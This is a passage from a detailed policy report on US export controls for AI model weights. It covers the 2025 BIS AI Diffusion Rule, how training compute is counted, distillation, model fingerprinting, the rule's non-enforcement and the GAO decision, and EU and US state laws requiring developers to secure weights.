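BIS also weighed the benefits of open weights against their risks, as NTIA had done six months earlier, and cited NTIA's report. It listed much the same benefits and added the example of translation applications, which small companies had built with expertise that the big laboratories lacked. Closed weights offered these benefits to few people, because only the developer, those who had an agreement with the developer, and anyone who stole the weights could use them directly. BIS concluded that "for now" the benefits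 of open weights outweighed the risks, and promised to keep monitoring.

BIS wanted to control closed weights mostly because of the risk of theft. A terrorist group that obtained one copy could more easily remove the safeguards and might have permanent access to the model's full abilities, and after one leak it would be difficult to stop others. BIS also wanted the most advanced models to spread in stages, so that people had time to understand each generation and develop protections before its weights became widely available.

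These two lines of reasoning are consistent only while open models lag behind closed ones. BIS considered a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations too dangerous to send to a well-guarded Brazilian company without a licence, but its developer could have published the same weights for anyone to download. The argument about theft applies even more strongly to published weights, since anyone can copy them without stealing. BIS was relying on the developers of the most advanced models to keep their weights private for commercial reasons. Most American laboratories were doing so in January 2025, but the rule did nothing to ensure that they continued.

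### Objections and replies

The rule had critics from the first day, and the docket eventually held 67 comments. NVIDIA, which makes most of the world's AI chips, was the angriest. Fortune's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration sweeping last minute export controls* (2025) reported that Ned Finkle, NVIDIA's vice-president for government affairs, called the rule a "200+ page regulatory morass, drafted in secret". In its statement, NVIDIA praised earlier governments for not dictating how companies designed and sold mainstream computers and software. Microsoft and Oracle had also lobbied against the rule, according to Fortune (2025). The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) accepted that export controls were an important tool but objected to this rule. It filed its objections in mid-April, a month before the deadline, to give the Trump administration time to take them into account,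 as Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit Burdensome AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explained. Kessler had told senators in February that he had reservations about the rule.

Most of this anger was about selling chips and building data centres, so it is weak evidence against the control on weights. Only a handful of companies were training closed models near 10^26 operations, and BIS expected the whole rule, including its chip controls, to add about 800 submissions to its workload. The weights provisions would mainly have burdened the developers who had to classify their models and the data centres that had to rebuild their security.

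The complaint about allies applies better to weights. Fortune listed Mexico, Switzerland, Poland and Israel among the friendly countries that faced restrictions, and European Union officials were among the critics. A government that gave Washington security assurances could have its chip quota doubled, but BIS offered no such route for weights. A German company could have hosted an American laboratory's model in Warsaw under the AIA exception, while a Polish company there would have needed a licence and should have expected a refusal. Poland belongs to both NATO and the European Union, so this difference was hard to justify on security grounds if the two sites were equally well guarded.

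In response, the rule's defenders mostly focused on the larger question of China. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo argued that the rule would protect national security without stifling innovation, and that it took account of allies' wish to share in the technology, as quoted in Fox Business' *Nvidia pushes back on Biden admin's 'misguided' AI order*. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy stressed in its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that countries able to obtain and widely deploy the most advanced models stood to gain a significant strategic edge. Anthropic, whose own weights the rule could have covered, gave the firmest support from industry. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) called the framework "essential to winning strategic competition with China" and asked the administration to keep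 and strengthen it. The comment emphasised chip smuggling and China's access to computing power, so even Anthropic was chiefly defending the chip controls.

Other critics thought the exemption for open weights made the control too easy to escape. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes publication as an "escape hatch". The Emirati company that needed a licence to send its model to Egypt could avoid the requirement by publishing the weights. CSIS feared that countries outside the list would turn to open models for this reason, and that China, through developers such as DeepSeek, would present itself as the champion of open AI while the United States built a closed ecosystem.

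A company could have avoided the paperwork by giving its model away, but that would have been expensive if it hoped to sell the model. The incentive to give a model away is more plausible for a government that funds a national model for prestige or independence and does not need the revenue.

*The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that BIS set out to control AI weights and then exempted most of them. This is true by number of models in circulation, and BIS intended it because it wanted to leave the vast majority of AI technology alone. When the rule appeared, the exemption applied to no known model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The objection would have grown stronger over time, because each better open model would have been exempt and could also have freed closed models of similar size from control. BIS preferred this to requiring licenses for weights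 when anyone could download equivalents.

Developers could also evade a control based on operations by using better training methods, which reach the same ability with less computing power. In its *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked officials to account for such progress, and for computing done outside a model's initial training, when they wrote and updated export rules. BIS had counted fine-tuning but not the computing power a model uses to answer questions, so a developer could improve a model's answers by letting it work longer on each one without adding to the total number of operations counted.

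## Why a legal definition of controlled weights is hard to write

On 26 December 2024, eighteen days before BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its language model DeepSeek-V3. On 20 January 2025, a week after the rule, it published the weights of R1, a model trained to reason step by step before answering. R1's ability and low cost shocked investors, and NVIDIA lost more value in a single day than any company in US stock market history (Meinhardt, Nong et al., *Beyond DeepSeek*, 2025).

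The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts V3's full training at 2.788 million GPU hours on NVIDIA's H800 chips, or about $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour, excluding earlier research and experiments. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that Meta had needed 30.84 million GPU hours on better chips to train Llama 3.1-405B, an open model that performed no better.

BIS exempted open models, so its control on weights did not apply to DeepSeek's releases. But BIS had treated 10^26 training operations as a rough sign of the next, more dangerous generation of models, and DeepSeek came close to the leading American models with about a thirtieth of that. Anyone who drafts such a rule has to decide how to count operations, how to keep the threshold up to date, and when an altered copy still counts as the controlled model, and someone must be able to prove that it does.

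### Counting the operations

The BIS example calculates training operations as 6 × parameters × training tokens. A model with 400 billion active parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 operations, which is below the January 2025 threshold. With 50 trillion tokens, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, and the developer would have needed a licence to export the weights. The model reaches the threshold at just under 42 trillion tokens, although its abilities don't change in any particular way at that point.

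The word "active" matters because many developers build mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, that makes about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which matches the figure from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. A more detailed formula in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives 2.9 × 10^24. Using all 671 billion parameters in the calculation would give 6 × 10^25, which is eighteen times too many.

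An official who did not trust the developer's figures could estimate the number of operations from hours of chip time, but would have to guess what share of their peak speed the chips achieved. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that training usually achieves between 15 and 35 per cent. For DeepSeek's chip hours, and the chips' peak speed in the 8-bit arithmetic DeepSeek used, this gives between 2.3 × 10^24 and 5.3 × 10^24 operations. With a range this wide, the official could still tell that a model was far below the threshold, but could not tell whether the law applied to a model near it.

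The formula was also designed for the main training run, but developers now improve models in other ways too. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that succeeded. Suppose the developer of the smaller model above has it write 10 trillion tokens of attempts and then trains it on them. The training adds 2.4 × 10^25 operations, for a total of 9.6 × 10^25. Writing the attempts takes two operations per active weight for each token, which adds 8 × 10^24 and brings the total to 1.04 × 10^26. Whether the exporter needs a licence therefore depends on whether writing the attempts counts as training.

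Synthetic data, meaning text that a model writes for use in training, raises the same question. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and one of its recitals includes synthetic data and fine-tuning in the total. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend counting only the main run. They found that fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent, and 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. Other companies also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and recounting each time would be impractical. But Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that improvements after the main run, which their count would leave out, can have the same effect as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute.

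Discarded runs are a bigger omission. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training of released models took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. The shares at two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3 and 22.6 per cent over slightly later periods. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, models the companies never released, and other research. These are shares of spending, and shares of operations may differ because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. A competitor that learns which ideas worked can skip many of the experiments, but the formula gives it the same total as the original developer for the same final run.

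The formula also leaves out computation at the time of use. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this computation might let a model trained below a threshold match one above it, although a model as weak as GPT-4 could probably not make good use of 100,000 times its normal computing power. If the threshold included this computation, a model's legal status would depend on how people use it, which an exporter of weights cannot know in advance. None of the regimes compared in *Beyond Training* (2026) attaches any duty to computation at the time of use.

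### The same ability from fewer operations

As training methods improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model. According to one well-known estimate, better algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where this gain came from. They swapped out the modern components of a small model one at a time and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same performance. Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements they studied made training 7.9 times more efficient than with an older design, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

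The largest gains depended on scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 8 times as efficient as the older LSTM at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to larger models and could account for a 3,360-fold gain in total efficiency. They attributed 88 per cent of it, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and training data. Their own models had at most 29 million parameters, so this is a long extrapolation. If the estimate is roughly right, a drafter cannot simply lower the threshold by a fixed percentage each year, because the gain depends on the size of the training run and on the older model chosen for comparison.

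In 2025, the number of operations used to train a model was already only loosely related to the model's ability. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of training compute next to its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Model | Released | Weights at release | Estimated training operations | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | July 2024 | open | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129.1 |
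| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | open | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | open | 3.5 × 10^24 | 139.9 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | closed | 3.8 × 10^26 | 137.7 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | closed | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | open | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |
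| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | March 2026 | closed | no estimate | 156.1 |

R1 scored about the same as GPT-4.5 with roughly a hundredth of the operations, though R1 had reasoning training, which GPT-4.5 lacked. Kimi K2.5 scored about the same as Grok 4 with less than an eightieth of the operations. Differences of a few points mean little because the margins of error overlap, and Epoch AI calls its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but these uncertainties are unlikely to explain such large gaps in compute.

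If these figures are right, ECCN 4E091 would have required OpenAI to get a licence to export GPT-4.5 but probably not the stronger GPT-5, unless GPT-5's training data had triggered the clause on distillation. BIS's moving threshold, tied to the best open model, would not have fixed this. Judging by Kimi K2.5, a developer needed only about 6 × 10^24 operations to match the best open model in early 2026, far below the fixed threshold of 10^26. Grok 4 would have remained controlled even though anyone could download a model with a similar score.

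Equal scores do not guarantee equal usefulness. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that later open models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the coding work that earns closed developers their money. This is probably too harsh on R1, since Meinhardt and colleagues report that many users found it good enough for their purposes. Outsiders are also losing the means to make such comparisons. Most of the leading closed models of 2026, including GPT-5.4, have no compute estimate in Epoch AI's data.

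### When an altered model is still the same model

People who download a model often change it. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, a model family made by the Chinese company Alibaba, according to the market researcher Counterpoint Research. A rule on weights has to cover at least some altered copies, or exporters could evade it by making a trivial edit.

Quantised models are easier to classify because they behave almost as they did before. Pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller, is harder to deal with. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tests a family of models that began as Meta's Llama-2-7B. Developers removed part of its structure, trained what remained on more text, and then fine-tuned the result on conversations. The final model clearly descends from Llama, but none of these steps is an obvious point at which it became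 a different model.

Developers can also merge models by combining their weights, with little or no further training. Suppose someone merges a controlled model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and another trained with 4 × 10^25. Adding the two totals puts the merged model well over the threshold, at 1.6 × 10^26, while averaging them puts it under, at 8 × 10^25, and the formula gives no reason to prefer either method.

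A model's nationality is also hard to define. DeepSeek trained a version of Meta's Llama on R1's outputs and published it as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, so an American company trained the original weights and a Chinese company trained them further. Thinking Machines, an American company, has in turn drawn on Chinese models. It largely followed DeepSeek-V3's design for its open model Inkling and began the later stages of training with synthetic data from Kimi K2.5, according to Counterpoint Research.

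### How much ability distillation transfers

A rule on altered copies may not cover distilled models. How much this matters depends on how much ability the smaller "student" model acquires from its "teacher", and recent experiments on this transfer give mixed results.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on worked solutions from three commercial models. Before training, the small model solved 0.76 per cent of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Training on questions and answers alone raised this to 3.43 per cent, while training on worked solutions raised it to 51.75 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash as the teacher, 53.57 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 54.78 per cent with GPT-5.4 mini. Gains were much smaller on the harder MATH benchmark, where the model scored 11.25 per cent after training on questions and answers alone and 16.33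 per cent with the best teacher. It may mainly have learned to write out its working, which is enough for school problems but not for difficult ones. Developers can make distillation less effective by hiding their models' reasoning, although summaries of that reasoning still helped the small model.

The effect of distillation also depends on the student's size. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), researchers trained students of four sizes to imitate a teacher's output probabilities. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the student with 0.6 billion parameters gained 4.3 percentage points and the one with 1.7 billion gained 2.6. The 4-billion student gained nothing, and the 8-billion student lost a point. The 4-billion student had solved only 48 per cent of the problems before distillation, so it had room to improve.

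*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes another experiment, in which the teacher was a procedure that called a model 3 to 85 times per problem. A student with 1.7 billion parameters never matched the teacher, however the researchers varied the training, but one with 4 billion outperformed it. The two studies used different methods, so they don't directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that distillation can pass on particular skills with few resources, but they are weak evidence that a small model can learn to do everything a large one can. All these students were also tiny compared with the models that export officials worry about.

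Distillation can take very little computing. DeepSeek used an R1 model to improve V3's reasoning during the last stage of training, which took 5,000 of V3's 2.788 million chip hours, or less than 0.2 per cent. A foreign company that distilled an American model on that scale would have stayed far below the one-tenth limit in the BIS distillation clause.

Some methods transfer capability to a student model without changing its weights, using written instructions that an export control on weights would not cover. *D-Skill* (2026) compares a strong model's attempts at a task with a weak model's and turns the differences into instructions for the weak one. It tested the method on spreadsheets, a simulated household and chess puzzles, and found that the instructions could work as well as retraining in the setting tested.

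### What a fingerprint can prove

If BIS suspects that a foreign company's model is an altered copy of a controlled one, investigators have to decide whether it was derived from the original or trained independently. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) defines the problem in these terms. Investigators need a fingerprint that survives alteration and does not appear in unrelated models.

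Some fingerprints are patterns that the weights already contain. A thief can rearrange a model's internal units without affecting its answers, which defeats a simple comparison of files. *SELF* (2025) therefore uses mathematical properties of the weights that rearranging does not change. A close match is evidence that one model derives from the other, but ordinary changes such as fine-tuning can make the match less clear. In the tests for *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, two parameter-based fingerprints weakened clearly on some of the fine-tuned models, while the paper's new fingerprint stayed close to a perfect match on all of them.

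The owner can instead implant a fingerprint in advance, for example by training the model to give an unusual reply to a secret prompt. Later changes to the model may erase this fingerprint. *CTCC* (2025) reports that one earlier method survived merging and fine-tuning better than pruning. *EverTracer* (2025) describes tests that removed 5 to 20 per cent of a model and merged it with others, and reports that its own fingerprint resisted merging better than its rivals. These tests mostly use standard alterations, and a capable thief who knows which method the investigators use might find a better way to hide the model's origin.

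False matches are also a danger. Models with the same architecture tend to develop similar patterns in their weights, as *Who Built This Model?* (2026) notes, so some resemblance is expected even without copying. Even a test that wrongly matched only one unrelated model in a thousand would give an agency about 100 false alarms if it checked 100,000 unrelated models.

If the suspect company sells only API access, investigators cannot inspect its weights and have to rely on the model's answers, which can mislead. The testing company Andon Labs found that GLM-5, a model from Z.ai, often called itself Claude, the name of Anthropic's models. Denain and Wu considered this weak evidence of distillation, since GLM-5 could have learned to do this from AI-written text on the web.

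Even a convincing match between two sets of weights shows only that they are related. A legal case would also have to establish who copied them, when they left the United States and whether the recipient had a licence. A suspect whose weights do not match could still have distilled the model, because a distilled model has weights of its own.

### Compute as a first filter, and the alternatives

Heim and Koessler give the fullest defence of compute thresholds. A developer can estimate training compute before starting, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the data or the design. A developer who uses less compute to avoid the rule, without improving its methods, generally gets a weaker model. A threshold of 10^26 operations also spares small companies, since training at that scale cost about $70 million in 2024 by Heim and Koessler's estimate.

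They admit that compute is only a crude measure of risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's errors in training, fewer errors tend to mean greater ability, and greater ability tends to mean greater risk, but each link is imperfect. They therefore want to use a compute threshold as a first filter to decide which developers must notify the government and test their models. The test results should then determine most of the developer's other obligations. By this standard, BIS relied too heavily on its threshold in January 2025, because it used the number of operations in training to decide who needed a licence, without testing what a model could do.

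The computer scientist Sara Hooker considers the relationship between compute and risk highly uncertain and fast-changing, and calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", as quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Heim and Koessler reply that she pays too little attention to what a threshold is for. The figures for R1 and Kimi K2.5 support her view of the relationship, but her objection is stronger against a licence requirement than against a duty to report, because an unnecessary licence requirement can stop a sale, while an unnecessary report is a small burden.

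*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) also defends compute as a simple but imprecise way to select models for closer attention. Pistillo and Villalobos warn that a developer can stay below a compute threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging a trained model or using more computation when the model is run.

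A fixed threshold can also become too broad. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 81 models will have passed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. Many of them may be unremarkable by then, while more efficient models of equal ability stay below the threshold. Experts also disagree on where to set it. Four proposals for international agreements, compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), would ban training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

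Anyone with the file can check a model's parameter count, unlike its training compute, but parameter count is a poor guide to ability. Alibaba released an open model with 235 billion parameters in April 2025 and an updated version of the same size in July. Epoch AI gives both the same estimate of training compute, yet the score rose from 139.7 to 145.8. TrendForce's *Kimi K3 Dominates Global Open-Source Models* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Almost any limit on size would catch it first, although several smaller closed models may well be more capable.

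A definition based on a ranking stays current, because the law can refer to the best models of the day or to those better than any open one. But which models it covers depends on who ranks them and by what measure. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind the closed frontier on a general index when Moonshot released it in November 2026. In cybersecurity the lag was six to seven months that autumn, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. A rule that exempted closed models once an open one matched them on the general index could therefore exempt some that were still well ahead in cyberattacks. Companies also have an incentive to game rankings, and Meinhardt and colleagues caution that many published scores come from the developers themselves.

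Tested capability comes closest to what governments care about, but officials can measure it only once the model exists, and by then thieves may have had a chance to steal the weights. The results can also be imprecise. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a simulated cyberattack ten times with each of two closed models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it twice and Anthropic's Mythos Preview three times, as Krikorian reports in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. A law that controlled any model with a success rate above 25 per cent would have treated the two differently because of a single run. Testers also can't take a model's refusals as evidence that it lacks a capability, since people who hold the weights can remove its safeguards.

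These weaknesses are a reason to combine measures. Heim and Koessler, for example, propose using compute first and testing second. China's October 2026 draft uses three tests. In its June 2026 order to Anthropic, BIS avoided having to define controlled weights by naming two models in a letter. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, objected that the models had not crossed any published threshold.

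## May 2025 to May 2026: a rule in print but not enforced

The Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. According to BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), Jeffrey Kessler had instructed enforcement officials not to enforce it. The bureau planned to publish a regulation formalising the rescission and to issue a replacement later. It argued that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. These were mostly complaints about the chip controls, and BIS gave no separate reason for dropping the control on weights.

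The rule's text, including ECCN 4E091, stayed in the regulations for eighteen months after May 2025, until BIS removed the entry in November 2026. Many people wrote as if the rule had already gone. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls*, for instance, reported that the department "has rescinded" it.

### The difference between repeal and non-enforcement

BIS repeals a rule by publishing a notice in the Federal Register that deletes the text, which ends exporters' duty to comply. If BIS only decides not to enforce the rule, the duty remains, and a later under secretary can reverse that decision with a memo. On paper, the rule became stricter while BIS was not enforcing it, because the compliance dates passed for the licence requirement and then for the security conditions.

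In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the announcement was itself a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, an agency must send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before it can take effect, and Congress can then use a special procedure to reject it. GAO answered in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision dated 12 May.

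The Commerce Department argued that it had only announced the start of a process and was free to decide how to use its enforcement officers. GAO agreed about the planned repeal, because the department admitted it had not taken any of the necessary steps. But GAO treated the instruction not to enforce as a final decision, and therefore as a rule, because it applied to every exporter, had no end date and was not part of any consultation. The AI Diffusion Rule itself remained "legally in effect".

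The Commerce Department could point to earlier cases in which GAO had let agencies be lenient without reporting to Congress. In one, the Education Department had gone a year without telling credit bureaus which borrowers had missed student loan payments. GAO answered that those borrowers still owed the money and the interest, and that penalties would resume after the year. It thought Commerce's case was closer to a regulator's decision that certain credit unions no longer had to report their income from overdraft fees. The distinction is narrow, since exporters also still had their legal duties. But Commerce had weakened its case by describing the rule's requirements in the past tense and by predicting a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

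The decision had little practical force because GAO cannot order an agency to enforce a rule, and Trump could have vetoed any resolution rejecting the announcement. The law firm Pillsbury reported that BIS had not submitted the announcement to Congress or said whether it would. Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026) on 18 May.

BIS could have ended the confusion at any time with a single notice, because Congress had exempted it from the usual duty to propose a rule and take comments. It probably waited because it wanted a replacement ready first. *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) quotes the government's agenda of planned rules, in which BIS wrote that it intended to rescind "portions" of the January 2025 changes and create a more streamlined framework. Developers could not tell from that wording whether the control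 on weights would be rescinded.

BIS sent a draft replacement rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March without giving a reason. Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters that officials had considered requiring foreign countries to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees before they could receive 200,000 chips or more. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) described a draft that would have required American approval to export AI chips anywhere in the world. The Commerce Department had promised on 5 March not to repeat Biden's "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" framework, but people who knew the draft told Freifeld that it also seemed quite burdensome. A former official thought the withdrawal reflected disagreement within the administration. Freifeld's account covers only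 chips and gives no sign that officials disagreed about weights.

### What a developer could safely do

Suppose an American laboratory had trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations and wanted to send the weights to a company in Singapore in June 2025. The regulations as written required a licence, which BIS would presumably have refused, but under Kessler's instruction nobody would have punished the laboratory for sending the weights without one.

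Lawyers and consultants gave conflicting advice. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* acknowledged that the text had not changed, but concluded that for compliance purposes ECCN 4E091 "has effectively been removed". Felice Laird, a trade consultant and former Commerce Department official, took the opposite view at a BIS advisory committee meeting in June 2025. Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is ‘Incredibly Unclear,’ Industry Officials Say* (2025) quoted her as saying she would advise clients "to comply with the rules as they are published". She did not want a client to have to defend itself by pointing to "something on the website".

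Laird worried about how long the laboratory would remain exposed to penalties. The government has five years to bring a case under the Export Control Reform Act, so it could penalise the laboratory for a June 2025 transfer until June 2030, well over a year into the next president's term. The laboratory would have a reasonable defence, since it had relied on a BIS press release, and prosecutors would struggle to prove the wilful violation that a criminal conviction requires. But BIS can impose civil penalties without proving intent, and it is uncertain how much protection the press release would give.

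The company in Singapore might also have been at risk. General Prohibition 10 of the EAR bars anyone from using, storing, transferring or servicing an item they know was exported in violation of the regulations. If the original transfer was illegal, anyone who later ran or hosted the model, knowing how it had arrived, could also be violating them. Pillsbury mentioned this prohibition as a complication when it advised exporters after the GAO decision. It recommended that they keep checking exports of chips and covered weights against the rule and decide for themselves how much risk to take.

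The firms differ partly because they wrote at different times. Baker McKenzie wrote when BIS had just promised a formal notice, and Pillsbury wrote after a year in which none had appeared. A careful laboratory could easily classify its weights, because it knew better than anyone how many operations it had used. Keeping a dated file with the calculation, the recipient's name and a copy of the BIS announcement was also easy. Applying for a licence was harder to justify, because the laboratory would have been asking BIS to apply a rule that BIS had disowned, and a refusal would have left the laboratory worse off than not applying.

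It was also unclear whether the parts of the rule that helped exporters still applied. Aaron Woolf of the Semiconductor Industry Association told the same meeting that some companies had heard they could still use the rule's new licence exceptions. GAO later concluded that the instruction had suspended those too. Morrison Foerster wrote in November 2026 that nobody had been sure since May 2025 which elements of the rule were still valid, particularly those BIS had used to write older guidance into the regulations.

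Few companies had weights above the threshold, so this uncertainty mattered more in the chip trade. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) argued that BIS had partially suspended its controls on selling advanced chips to Chinese firms when it stopped enforcing the rule. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance stating that sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China needed a licence, but that firms could keep using chips they had already bought. FDD took the guidance as a sign that American companies had been making such sales illegally.

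### The guidance on chips and model training

BIS issued three guidance documents with the May 2025 announcement. The law firm Steptoe saw them as evidence that the administration was changing its strategy on AI export controls rather than retreating from them. None dealt with exports of weights, but one dealt with how developers produce weights.

In that policy statement on training, BIS (2025) explained when existing rules could require a licence for helping to train a model for a company headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The rules could apply to anyone who exported advanced chips to a cloud provider or transferred chips already abroad, and to Americans who provided any support or service, but only if they knew the model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Steptoe stressed that "knowledge" in the EAR includes being aware that such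 a use is highly probable, so a supplier cannot protect itself by avoiding questions. BIS also warned that, even without a violation, it might add foreign companies to its Entity List, which restricts what they can buy from the United States.

This was much narrower than the AI Diffusion Rule's red flag on training, which had applied regardless of the model's purpose. Under the statement, a Chinese company that rented American chips in Malaysia to train an ordinary commercial model did not trigger a licence requirement. National Law Review warned that once BIS formally repealed the rule, no American export control would restrict the rental of computing power for AI development in China. It also noted that the rule had placed some of the burden of checking on cloud providers, while the guidance placed it mainly on chip sellers, who were expected to investigate the cloud providers they supplied.

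In another document, on Chinese chips, BIS presumed that Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D had been made in violation of American export rules, so General Prohibition 10 could apply to anyone, anywhere, who used them. Akin noted an exception for people who obtained a chip only to test what it could do. In the last document, BIS listed eleven warning signs that a buyer might divert chips, and checks that sellers should make. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* concluded that the guidance imposed additional checks on companies, although BIS had presented the day's main news as relief from regulation.

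### Open weights in the AI Action Plan

*America's AI Action Plan*, published by the White House on 23 July 2025, recommended encouraging open weights. NTIA had only advised against restricting them a year earlier. The plan cited the familiar benefits for start-ups and for organisations with sensitive data. It also cited the "geostrategic value" of open American models, which might become the standard in business and research worldwide.

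Developers would still decide whether to publish their models. The government would help mainly by giving researchers and start-ups better access to computing power, and by encouraging small businesses to adopt open models. The plan called for exporting complete packages of American chips, models and software to allies. It also called for defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies to help AI companies protect their work from hackers and disloyal employees. The plan was a statement of policy and did not change the EAR, but it made a new general licence requirement for weights look unlikely.

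### Laws that require developers to guard weights

While BIS left its control unenforced, the European Union and two American states were introducing duties for developers to protect weights from theft and to disclose how they did so.

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
| Models covered | presumed above 10^25 training operations | above 10^26 | above 10^26 |
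| Revenue test for the main duties | none | over $500 million a year | over $500 million a year |
| Protection of weights | adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | publish and follow the company's own security practices | closely modelled on California |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
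| Status in December 2026 | duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | in force since 1 January 2026 | takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act (2024) places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on developers of models with "systemic risk". The law presumes a model has such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, although the developer can contest this and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity. A recital lists model theft, accidental leaks and unauthorised releases as examples of what the security should prevent.

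Developers who publish their weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some paperwork, such as keeping technical documentation for the authorities. They lose this exemption if the model has systemic risk. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 each took fewer than 10^25 operations to train, so two of the strongest open models of the past year would not have been presumed to have systemic risk.

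The Act does not define adequate cybersecurity. Developers can show that they comply by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted for the Commission and completed in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories to that chapter promise to define a "security goal" stating which kinds of attacker their defences should stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. Signatories must also keep a register of every stored copy of the weights, prevent copying to devices they do not manage, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and harden the interfaces through which employees and software reach them.

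The drafters also exempted models not worth stealing, which they defined as those less capable than at least one model whose weights are publicly available. The security duties end once a developer publishes or securely deletes the weights. BIS had followed the same reasoning with its moving threshold, but the code compares capabilities directly instead of training operations, which leads to arguments about which model is more capable.

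#### California

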